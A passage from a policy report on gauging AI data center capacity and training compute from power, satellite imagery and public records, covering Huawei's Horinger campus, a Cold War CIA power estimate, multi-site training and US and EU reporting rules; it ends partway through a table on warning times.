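Official policy narrows the search, however. China's "East Data, West Compute" program aims to put the largest data centers in western regions with plentiful energy, and names Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia as hubs. Local officials also proudly announce projects. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) searched Chinese-language sources for the official terms for AI computing centers and found 207 Chinese-owned centers, 106 operating and 101 announced.

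That list is probably incomplete, since a government-affiliated analyst counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024. Most of the sites appear to be small. Strider and SCSP found about 750 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second) planned or running at 184 sites, or roughly four exaflops per site. That is 2,000 to 4,000 H100-equivalents each, depending on the precision used, so a count of data centers is a poor measure of frontier scaling.

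Regional plans have the same weakness as US queues. Projects already operating made up only 7.46 percent of Inner Mongolia's planned investment in computing, according to Trivium China (2026), and the central government has repeatedly warned local officials against wasteful building.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026), a study of Huawei's campus near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, is the best test of how much an outsider can learn about a large Chinese site. It estimates the campus at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on seven detailed satellite images, local announcements, company statements, and Epoch AI's cooling model and knowledge of Huawei's chips.

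| Date | Main evidence | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Official ceremony, then land clearing | 0 | 0 |
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete, with fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete, with fans turning and cars outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete, with fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 22, 2026 (projected) | Building 2: completion notice plus three months | 216 MW | 104,000 |
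| February 17, 2028 (projected) | Building 6: earlier construction times | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Much of the evidence that buildings were running came from their fans. Many satellites record each color a fraction of a second apart, so only a turning fan leaves colored smears in the image. In March 2026, Epoch AI also saw what looked like water vapor above Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 had its towers by then but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI waited two more months before counting it as fully operational.

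Cooling also helped distinguish AI buildings from ordinary ones. Crews cleared three zones at the same time in 2023, and the bare ground didn't show which would hold AI chips. Two zones later received enough cooling for AI work, but the third didn't. An estimate of the campus's AI capacity based on cleared land would have been too high.

Epoch AI's usual margin of error puts the campus's IT power between about 121 and 238 MW. The computing figure is less certain because it depends on which Huawei chips are inside and on a report that about 76 percent of racks in the surrounding development zone are occupied. If Huawei had filled every rack, the campus would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

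For Building 2, Epoch AI had a local government notice from around September 23, 2026, reporting that the building had passed a completion step, and it allowed three months to install the servers. For Building 6, it averaged two estimates, one based on earlier buildings at Horinger, which took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, and the other on a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus, which took about 550 days. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips.

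Under the 2028 projection, the campus's power would double but its computing capacity would grow by only 74 percent. One report suggests a second phase could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings. Nobody has confirmed this, and only one new building was under construction in August 2026, so forecasts should not include the expansion yet.

Horinger was built more slowly than Abilene. Its first 42 MW came 20 months after land clearing, while Abilene had 103 MW running after 16 months. Horinger reached 170 MW after 34 months, while Abilene reached 824 MW after 29. A quarter of the racks in the Horinger area reportedly stand empty, so a shortage of chips or customers seems a more likely cause of the slower pace than a shortage of power. One campus isn't enough evidence to determine how fast China could build if it had enough chips.

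The official ceremony and the cleared land gave 20 months' warning of first power, more than at Abilene. A Chinese campus built at full speed could give less warning. Horinger is also still small by US standards. In November 2026, Epoch AI put its computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

### What Epoch AI's coverage means for warning

Epoch AI estimates that it has found 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. It divides the capacity it has found by an estimate of all the AI chips in use, so errors in either number affect the result.

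The central estimates imply that at least about half of the missing capacity is in the US rather than in secretive countries. Epoch AI's analysis of customs records suggests that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China. Even if every site in the database were American, it would be missing US capacity equal to 27 percent of the world total, or about half of the gap. Since the database includes foreign sites, the US share of the gap must be larger on these estimates. At the top of the interval, however, the whole gap could be abroad.

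Much of what Epoch AI's database misses is probably in smaller or older data centers. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can overlook sites under 100 MW, and it mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. A new gigawatt campus is much more likely to appear in the database than the 45 percent figure suggests. But a government shouldn't treat a foreign site's absence from the database as evidence that the site doesn't exist.

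Analysts can have a fair idea of how much computing a country has without knowing where most of it is, as China shows. ChinaTalk estimates that the country has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal purchases, smuggled chips and domestic production. Horinger would account for less than 5 percent of that. ChinaTalk's total fits Epoch AI's figure of about 10 percent, though the two share some data. But analysts cannot tell from a national total that one developer is about to bring a large share of that computing together.

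A campus's location may not reveal its user's nationality either. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use another million H100-equivalents remotely (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), many of them in Southeast Asia. It doubts that they can use these chips for large training runs, because of communication delays. Those delays matter if a developer splits one run across scattered sites, but they should matter little if all the chips are on one foreign campus and only the engineers are in China.

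### How the CIA measured a Soviet uranium plant

Intelligence analysts have long tried to estimate a secret plant's power from fragments of evidence. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA nuclear analyst, described the best-documented success in *The Decryption of a Picture*.

In August 1958, Charles Reeves showed a colleague a photograph from *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine, of the control room of the electric grid in the Urals. A large board on the wall represented power stations, lines and substations. Reeves had run a similar control room for Boston's electric company. The CIA had hired him to work out how much electricity went to Soviet nuclear sites, because the output of a plant making bomb material was proportional to the power it used.

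One of those sites was at Verkh Neyvinsk, north of Sverdlovsk. It enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and takes an enormous amount of electricity.

The photograph seemed useless at first. Soviet censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture was cropped. Reeves didn't know what the symbols meant, how large an area the board covered or which way was north. The Soviet government treated information about the region's electricity as secret, and the CIA's only serious studies of the whole network were two German intelligence reports from 1944.

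Then he recognized the Kama hydroelectric plant. It had 24 small generators, so its panel was unusually long, and a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of its connections. According to published reports, two high-voltage lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk. He followed them across the board to that substation, and a line from there led to others. He could check some of his guesses because British engineers had visited two of the power stations in 1957 and counted five large generators at one and eight at the other, which matched the numbers of dots on the panels.

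Reeves took five more months to fill in the rest, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. By luck, a less tightly cropped copy of the magazine picture also turned up, and it pointed to a substation at Verkh Neyvinsk that had been cut off in the first copy.

The Soviet press had described two lines from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but only one appeared to arrive there. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the first line's length as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead of Sverdlovsk, so the line was going to the uranium plant there.

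Reeves also had photographs from camera balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union. They showed the strips cut through the forest for power lines, and the width of one strip suggested how many lines it carried. Photographs from a balloon recovered from the sea near Iceland showed that the power line route from Nizhnyaya Tura bypassed the nearest big industrial city, so the power station was there to supply the nuclear sites.

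In April 1959, Reeves estimated that Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and analysts concluded from the pictures that his figure was only about 10 percent too high, which would put the true supply near 910 MW. Their figure was also an estimate, since it came from photographs and not a meter reading. Reeves had also estimated 150 MW for the plutonium site at Kyshtym, but clouds covered it during the flight, so analysts couldn't check that figure.

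### Where the comparison breaks down

Reeves's stated margin of error was much narrower than Epoch AI's, even though he had far worse images. His success supports the idea that a plant using hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide from an analyst who patiently combines partial records. It provides much less evidence about early warning.

The CIA already knew or suspected where the nuclear sites were, so Reeves never had to find one. The plant was also running long before he measured it. The first high-voltage line from Nizhnyaya Tura had gone into service in August 1951, nearly eight years before his estimate. The estimate helped the US judge how much uranium the Soviet Union could enrich, but it gave no advance notice of the plant.

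Power use was an unusually good guide to a diffusion plant's output because the plant ran the same process continuously, but analysts still needed to know how efficient that process was. Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into Soviet diffusion plants but was very uncertain about how much uranium they produced.

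Electricity use then stopped being a reliable guide to Soviet uranium enrichment, and US analysts missed the change. Centrifuges separate uranium by spinning it, and modern ones need about one-fiftieth as much electricity as diffusion for the same work. The Soviet Union opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957, in the same closed city as the plant Reeves measured, and finished a full industrial plant there by 1964. In an estimate that July, US intelligence analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

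Power data couldn't have revealed the change, as a rough calculation shows. At modern efficiency, 20 MW of centrifuges could do as much work as 1,000 MW of diffusion. Early Soviet centrifuges needed more power, but 20 MW is far less than the 150 MW margin of error in Reeves's estimate, so output could have doubled without a noticeable change in the power supply.

AI chips and training methods are also becoming more efficient, as uranium enrichment did when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, though recent hardware gains of around 40 percent a year are far smaller than that jump. So an observer may measure a foreign campus's power correctly and still misjudge what its owner can do with it.

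### Dispersed and concealed sites

The UAE reportedly plans to replace one huge campus with smaller sites, some of them underground. The National points out that every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling. Splitting up the campus would therefore create more construction to find, but each site would be smaller and easier to mistake for an ordinary data center.

Suppose a developer spreads 1 GW over ten sites of 100 MW, and observers have an even chance of finding each one. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of missing all ten is about one in 1,000. On average, though, observers would find only five, so they would know that a program existed but put its size at 500 MW. They would also have to show that the sites were working together, which they couldn't do from images.

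Computers built underground still have to release their heat into the air or a body of water. Excavation, power lines and cooling equipment can all leave signs on the surface. The Soviet Union put nuclear facilities inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk, and moved its first plutonium complex to a lakeside partly to avoid the steam from cooling towers. By 1965, US intelligence had nevertheless identified every Soviet site that produced bomb material. But the plutonium complex dated from 1947 and the mountain site from 1950, so this doesn't show that either was found before it started working.

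In small countries, analysts can also check national electricity data. CIA economists tried to estimate how much electricity nuclear programs used by subtracting ordinary consumption from total generation, and the same approach could work where one campus uses a large share of a country's electricity. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or 5 percent of the UAE's consumption in 2025. In China, which uses more than 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, the same campus would account for less than 0.1 percent, and analysts would need data for a single province or city to notice it.

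## What does a campus's power reveal about the models trained there?

A campus's power sets a loose limit on how large a training run it can support, and even an exact limit wouldn't show what the model can do. With current Nvidia chips, 1 GW of IT power could support a run of about 8 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. That figure could plausibly range from 6 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^28, depending on the chips, how efficiently they run and how much of the campus the developer uses.

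### From megawatts to training operations

| Step | Worked example | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Power to chips | 1 GW / (1,200 W × 1.74) = 479,000 chips | Type of chip, and whether every rack is full |
| Chips to computing capacity | 479,000 × 2.5 = 1.2 million H100-equivalents | Numerical precision the developer uses |
| Capacity to one training run | 1.2 million × 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second × 40% × 8.64 million seconds = 8.2 × 10^27 operations | Share of the campus, utilization, length of the run |
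| Training run to capability | No reliable formula | Algorithms, data, training methods |

The 1.74 is the GB200 server overhead of 1.53 multiplied by the IT overhead of 1.14. Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into useful training calculations. Hardware failures and time spent waiting for data account for the rest.

Nvidia's data sheets support the chip figures but are easy to misread. The sheet for the 72-chip NVL72 rack lists 720 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, or 10^16 per chip. That assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations, and Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs don't use it. Without sparsity the figure is 5 × 10^15 per chip, which is 2.5 times the H100's. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so an analyst who confuses the units can be off by a factor of two.

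News reports can contain much bigger mistakes. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 server racks. At 72 chips per rack, that would be 7.2 million GPUs, which would need about 15 GW, far more than any campus has. The article also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying the run used more than 100,000 GPUs, which would need a plausible 210 MW.

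The power figures also fit a real campus. SpaceX's stock-market filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as server power only and estimates the cluster's full IT power at 239 MW. The formula gives 230 MW, about 4 percent less than Epoch AI's estimate.

The 40 percent utilization is less certain. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3 in 2024, but at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent, that would take 73 days, which is plausible but doesn't confirm the rate. The lowest reported figure is 11 percent, from an internal xAI memo about the company's utilization described by the Miami Herald (2026). That figure may include idle chips, so it may not be comparable.

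The next table changes the assumptions for the same 1 GW. The chip rows use Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity per megawatt at real campuses.

| Assumption | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|
| Base case: GB200-class chips, 40% utilization, whole campus | 8.2 × 10^27 |
| H100 and H200 chips, as at Colossus 1 in early 2025 | 4.9 × 10^27 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips, as at New Carlisle | 5.4 × 10^27 |
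| Chips expected at Stargate UAE in 2028 | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| 20% utilization | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| 50% utilization | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| A quarter of the campus | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| Lowest value of each | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Highest value of each | 1.7 × 10^28 |

The highest result is 28 times the lowest. An analyst who knows which chips the campus uses can reduce that ratio to about ten. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing how much of the campus the training run uses. Errors in the power estimate widen the range further, and a longer run raises every result in proportion.

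### How much of a campus one run uses

The few runs with known chip counts suggest that developers often train on much less compute than they have. Grok 4 was trained on 100,000 H100-equivalents, half of what Colossus 1 had by February 2025. Astra was trained on 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 250,000 H100s, which is roughly a quarter of what Abilene has now that all eight buildings are complete. OpenAI trains frontier models at both Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater sites, but it hasn't said publicly where it trained Astra.

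Much of the remaining capacity serves users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of the company's computing. That share is an average across many sites, so one campus could have spent months on a single run.

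Satellite images can't show how a developer divides a campus's computing capacity, since the chips give off heat whatever they are running. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. The same capacity could go into one much larger run, and the site would look the same from above. The buildings on a campus may not share a network, which would make it hard to train one model across them.

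The division can also change quickly. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), training now includes work such as pre-training on large amounts of text, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Microsoft can use its network to move these jobs between its Fairwater sites as capacity becomes available.

### New tenants in old buildings

In May 2026, Anthropic gained the use of more than 220,000 GPUs without new construction. xAI had built Colossus 1 for its own models, but Anthropic agreed to take the whole site, with access to more than 300 MW within the month. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 276,000 H100-equivalents, which would add 23 percent to the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. xAI continued to use Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

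Observers could tell from construction, well in advance, that Colossus 1 would have a lot of computing power, but not that Anthropic would be the one using it. A rental contract can matter as much as a new substation to a government trying to predict which developer will pull ahead, and the public may learn of the contract only a few weeks before the computing power becomes available.

The new capacity wasn't mainly for training either. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says it would directly benefit paying subscribers. Demand had grown far beyond the company's plans. Still, moving users to Colossus 1 could free chips for training at other sites, so a campus that never trains a model can affect the size of the models its tenant trains elsewhere.

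Tenant changes can also make historical data misleading. Epoch AI's table of record-setting sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, 20 months before the deal. The table seems to apply the current user to every earlier date, so a researcher who matched the table to model releases would credit Anthropic with the computing behind xAI's models. Colossus 2 is harder to assign because nobody has published how its three listed users divide it.

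### Training one model at several sites

To train one model across several campuses, developers usually put a copy of it at each site. Each copy processes different data and calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The sites then average their changes before the next step. Averaging at every step requires very fast connections, and one slow site delays all the others.

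Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets each site take many steps alone before it shares its accumulated changes. If the sites synchronize every *H* steps, they send about *H* times less data:

average change = sum over sites of (old parameters − new parameters) / number of sites

A second optimization step then uses this average to update the shared model. In a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites also don't have to wait for each other. A central program merges the updates that have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data, and a site that was offline can catch up later.

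*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centers can often provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over such links. The method can also combine different generations of chips in one run, so a developer could use an older campus and a new one together.

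*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with its method performed about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. In simulations with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, 88 percent of the time went to useful work under the new method, compared with 58 percent under the conventional one. The physical experiments used only about a thousand chips.

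Another experiment added chips at other locations whenever they became available. With up to four times the usual number of chips for part of the run, training took 62 percent as long. A run could therefore temporarily use idle capacity at campuses that outside observers don't associate with it.

These experiments were tiny by frontier standards. One of the larger ones trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/17,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also warns that the method reduces communication between sites by combining their updates less effectively. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works at the size of a frontier model.

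However, developers have trained frontier models across several sites with the conventional method. *Multicluster training*, a set of public notes, records that Google trained the first Gemini across multiple sites and that OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Google later split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Nvidia has tested the approach by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

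Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and one of its managers describes a network of sites working on a single training job. This is the company's own claim, and it isn't tied to a named model. There is strong public evidence of joint training across nearby sites, but weaker evidence of frontier runs across distant campuses. Still, the obstacles to long-distance training seem to be engineering and cost, so it would be risky for a forecaster to assume that developers will keep each run on one campus.

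If OpenAI could use all of Abilene and both Fairwater sites together, it would have about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's June figures and projections. That is more than twice as many as at Abilene alone. Microsoft also uses the Fairwater sites, so OpenAI probably has access to less than this total.

### Better chips and algorithms

OpenAI's reported power use grew 9.5 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from about 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17 times over the same period, so each megawatt came to support about 1.8 times as much computing. Tracking power alone would have underestimated the growth in computing by nearly half.

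Replacing chips can also increase a campus's computing capacity without increasing its power. A 1 GW campus filled with H100s would have about 720,000 H100-equivalents. Refitting it with GB200-class chips would raise that to 1.2 million, and total power and cooling could stay the same. Estimates based on power can also be too high. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 18 percent as much IT power as Colossus 2 had in August, but only 7 percent as much computing capacity.

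Algorithms are harder to track because they leave no physical evidence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still held, a given amount of computing would achieve what took 2.8 times as much a year earlier. If hardware efficiency also improved by 40 percent over that year, a campus could do the equivalent of about four times as much computing with the same power.

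That calculation is only illustrative. The study's range, a halving every five to 14 months, implies yearly gains from algorithms of 1.8 to 5.3 times, and the study predates most of today's training methods. A campus also gets the hardware gain only if its owner replaces the chips. But even at the low end, a two-year-old rule about how many megawatts a given capability requires would be badly out of date.

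Efficiency affects comparisons between developers less than it affects predictions of absolute capability. If everyone learns the same techniques, the developer with the most compute still has an advantage. A developer that keeps a better method secret can do more than outsiders would predict from its electricity supply, and they may not learn of this until it releases a model.

### Total capacity or the largest campus

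Reinforcement learning is another reason for outsiders to look beyond the largest campus. It has a model attempt many tasks, then adjusts the model to make the approaches that worked more likely. Generating the attempts can take much of the computing, and separate groups of chips can do it with only occasional updates to their copies of the model. This work is therefore easier to spread across sites than pre-training, which has to combine changes from all the chips at nearly every step.

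Research run by AI systems should spread across campuses even more easily. A thousand AI agents testing different ideas don't need to be on one campus, because each experiment can run on its own small group of chips. The number of experiments then depends on the developer's total computing capacity, including any it rents.

The two measures give quite different results for the leading developers. The table compares Epoch AI's estimate of each developer's total computing in December 2025 with the developer's largest site at that time, as listed in Epoch AI's June 2026 data. Figures are in H100-equivalents.

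| Developer | Total computing (90% interval) | Largest listed site | Site as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | Up to 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | New Albany, 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | Temple, 170,000 | 17% |
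| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | Colossus 2, 280,000 | 45% |

Anthropic ranked first by largest site, and Google DeepMind ranked fourth. Google DeepMind ranked second by total computing, though its interval is wide enough that it may have been first. The largest-site measure is especially misleading for Google because Google spreads its computing over many sites and has the longest record of training across them.

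Total capacity is therefore probably the better indicator for reinforcement learning, experiments and AI-run research, while the largest campus still matters for pre-training. But the total is harder to estimate from construction, because small sites and rented chips are easy to miss. For Google and Meta, the total also depends on how much computing the parent company gives its AI lab. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its total power over several years.

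The total in H100-equivalents can also overstate how much compute a developer could use in one training run. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, and combining all three types in a single run would be hard.

### When the power limit is useful

A campus's power still limits how much training it can do. A 100 MW campus with GB200-class chips would need more than three years to perform 10^28 operations at 40 percent utilization. An observer who knew that the developer had no other computing could safely rule out a run of that size next year, whatever the developer announced.

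The limit is most informative for runs near the largest anyone could attempt, and much less useful for repeats of older ones. A run the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would need only about 61 MW of GB200-class chips for 100 days. Many ordinary data centers could supply that, and better algorithms might let a developer match Grok 4 with less. The owner of a small campus may therefore still be able to match the models of a year or two ago.

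Even near the frontier, developers can choose to use far less computing for a training run than their hardware allows. If OpenAI had stopped serving users in December 2025 and somehow put all its computing into one 100-day run, it could have performed about 1.2 × 10^28 operations. Under the same assumptions, Astra's 100,000 GPUs would have performed about 1.7 × 10^27, or one-seventh as many. Astra's actual total is unknown because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long the run lasted or how efficiently it used the chips.

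The limit is most useful over a year or so, when analysts know most of the sites a developer can use and roughly which chips it holds. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra. Those GPUs would need about 835 MW of IT power, close to Abilene's 824 MW. Abilene may not be the site, but one campus already has roughly the power for a run with four times as many chips. A forecaster should take a run of that size in 2027 seriously, although the power alone can't show whether OpenAI will use the chips to train one large model, train many smaller ones or serve its existing users.

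## What do governments know, and what could they do with the warning?

Utilities, regulators and customs officers already have records of much that outside forecasters have to estimate, such as how much power a data center campus has contracted for and how many servers a company has imported. But no US agency has said publicly that it combines these records. The main federal and European reporting rules cover only data centers that are already running, so they give no warning of new ones.

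### What public bodies hold

| Record | Who holds it in the US | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity contracts | Utilities, often state utility regulators | Sometimes a redacted copy |
| Connection requests and grid studies | Utilities and grid operators | Mostly regional totals |
| Demand forecasts | Utilities, grid operators, federal energy regulators | Regional forecasts without customers' names |
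| Permit files | State environmental agencies, local building departments | Most of the file, minus trade secrets |
| Customs entries | Customs and Border Protection | Mostly totals by product |
| Export licenses for chips | The Commerce Department | Very little |
| Spy-satellite images | Intelligence agencies | Almost nothing |

The electricity contract is probably the most useful of these. Large customers often sign one before the utility builds their substation, and the contract can state how many megawatts they will take each year. In *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard write that utilities ask state regulators to keep such contracts confidential and that regulators often agree.

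A utility's figures can differ a lot from outside estimates. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* describes a Harvard-led study that mapped 403 large US data centers and estimated that those in Virginia used about 15 percent of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centers bought 28 percent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two figures cover different customers and areas, but Dominion also has meter data that the researchers lacked.

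Customs entries could help governments track chips, which power records don't show. They list the goods, their value and the importer. However, the importer may be a server assembler, and the entry doesn't show which campus the servers are going to. Spy satellites are most useful for foreign campuses, because US rules restrict their use over domestic sites.

Officials can learn more from these records by combining them. Texas's environmental regulator had an application for a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene by about August 2024. If the developers had already asked the utility for their larger grid connection, an official with both records could have estimated the campus's size seven months before the public did.

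Texas has come closest to assembling such a file. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers in August 2026, and ERCOT, the grid operator, sent a survey to 461 data-center projects that want at least 25 MW. The survey's more than 250 questions cover who controls each project and how much of its own power it will generate, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT is also checking whether large projects are ready to build, for example by asking for permits and a lease or deed.

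About 95 percent of the projects had answered by early December. ERCOT keeps individual answers confidential unless a developer agrees to publish them, and only six had indicated they would, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). For now, Texas officials therefore know far more about planned campuses than outsiders do. The audit is a single survey, so its answers will go out of date as projects change hands or shrink.

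A continuing record would be more useful. In October, the US Department of Energy argued for one in a filing about PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves much of the eastern US. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the department wanted to track whether each project starts, falls behind schedule, shrinks or gets canceled. The department wanted the right customers to pay for new power plants, but an office that wanted warning of frontier scaling would need the same information.

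Part of this may already be on the way. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a registry of customers that use 50 MW or more, apparently for PJM's territory.

### What the reporting rules cover

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Threshold | Timing | Covers plans? | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
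| US data-center energy survey | Proposed | 1 MW of IT power | Yearly, on the previous year | No | Totals only |
| US utility sales report | Passed by Congress | Not clear | Yearly | No | Not clear |
| US computing-cluster rule | Proposed in 2024, never took effect | 10^20 operations a second | Quarterly | Yes, six months ahead | Nothing on individual companies |
| EU energy reporting | In force | 0.5 MW of IT power | Yearly, on the previous year | No | Totals only |
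| Texas audit | Nearly complete | 25 MW requested | Once | Yes | Totals, plus volunteers' answers |

The US government has only begun to count data centers' electricity use. Utilities report their sales to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) under broad categories such as residential and commercial, which don't show data centers separately.

In March 2026, EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC, and identified 196 companies to survey. The questions covered on-site generation, which utility sales records would miss. In a letter published that month by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), senators urged the agency to make annual reporting mandatory, which federal law already allows for major energy consumers. EIA (2026) replied in April that it planned a mandatory national survey.

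The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a national survey of data center energy use, Form EIA-872, on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that about 1,400 respondents would file once a year from 2027. The notice doesn't list the questions or confirm that companies must answer. The public can comment until January 26.

Because each form would cover the previous year, a campus that started running in January 2027 wouldn't appear until 2028. EIA would also collect the answers under a 2018 law that restricts them to statistical uses, so it couldn't tell another department that a particular campus was about to double in size unless the company consented.

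The survey could still improve forecasts indirectly. If EIA compared the survey answers with Epoch AI's estimates and published only the average error, analysts would learn whether Epoch's usual factor of 1.4 is about right.

EIA's yearly generator form already covers planned power plants as well as existing ones (EIA, 2025). A gas plant beside a data center campus could therefore appear in federal data before the campus does, although the form may miss a plant with no connection to the public grid.

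Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026). The act would require utilities to report their sales to data centers separately (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Those reports would cover past sales and leave out power that a data center campus generates for itself.

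The act, which was on its way to President Trump for signature, also shortens the approval process for large energy projects, according to *資料中心自負電力成本 跨黨派法案國會過關 將送川普簽署* in 世界新聞網, a US Chinese-language newspaper. Permit applications may then give outsiders less warning than they do now.

The government would have learned much more about AI from the computing-cluster rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The rule would have required US companies to report every quarter on any cluster with very fast internal links that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, and on any such cluster they planned to acquire within six months. They would also have had to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

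At 8-bit precision, that threshold equals about 50,500 H100-equivalents, which would need 42 MW of IT power with GB200-class chips. Abilene's first building alone would have exceeded it. Six months' notice is much less than the 16 months that land clearing gave at Abilene, but the government would have learned the site's computing capacity, which satellites can't measure. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025.

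Since 2024, the EU has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report each site's energy use, floor area, water use and other data every year. The reporting form has no question about AI training. National governments and the European Commission keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

A stalled US bill would require AI data centers above 50 MW to file yearly environmental reports, which the Environmental Protection Agency would post online except for confidential commercial information. Those reports would also concern existing facilities. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the Democrats' new House majority could revive the idea in January.

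### What 6, 12, 24 or 48 months would allow

The next table matches four lengths of warning with proposals from AI policy research. The timing is a rough judgment based on how long similar work has taken.

| Warning | A sign that can give it | Action | What officials need to know besides power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Purchase of a building to refit | Arrange tests of the next model | The developer, the training dates, how to get access |
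| 12 months | Land clearing, before first power | Hire testers and build new tests | Which capabilities to test |
| 24 months | Land clearing, before 1 GW | Set security standards for the campus | The tenant, and where it keeps its models |
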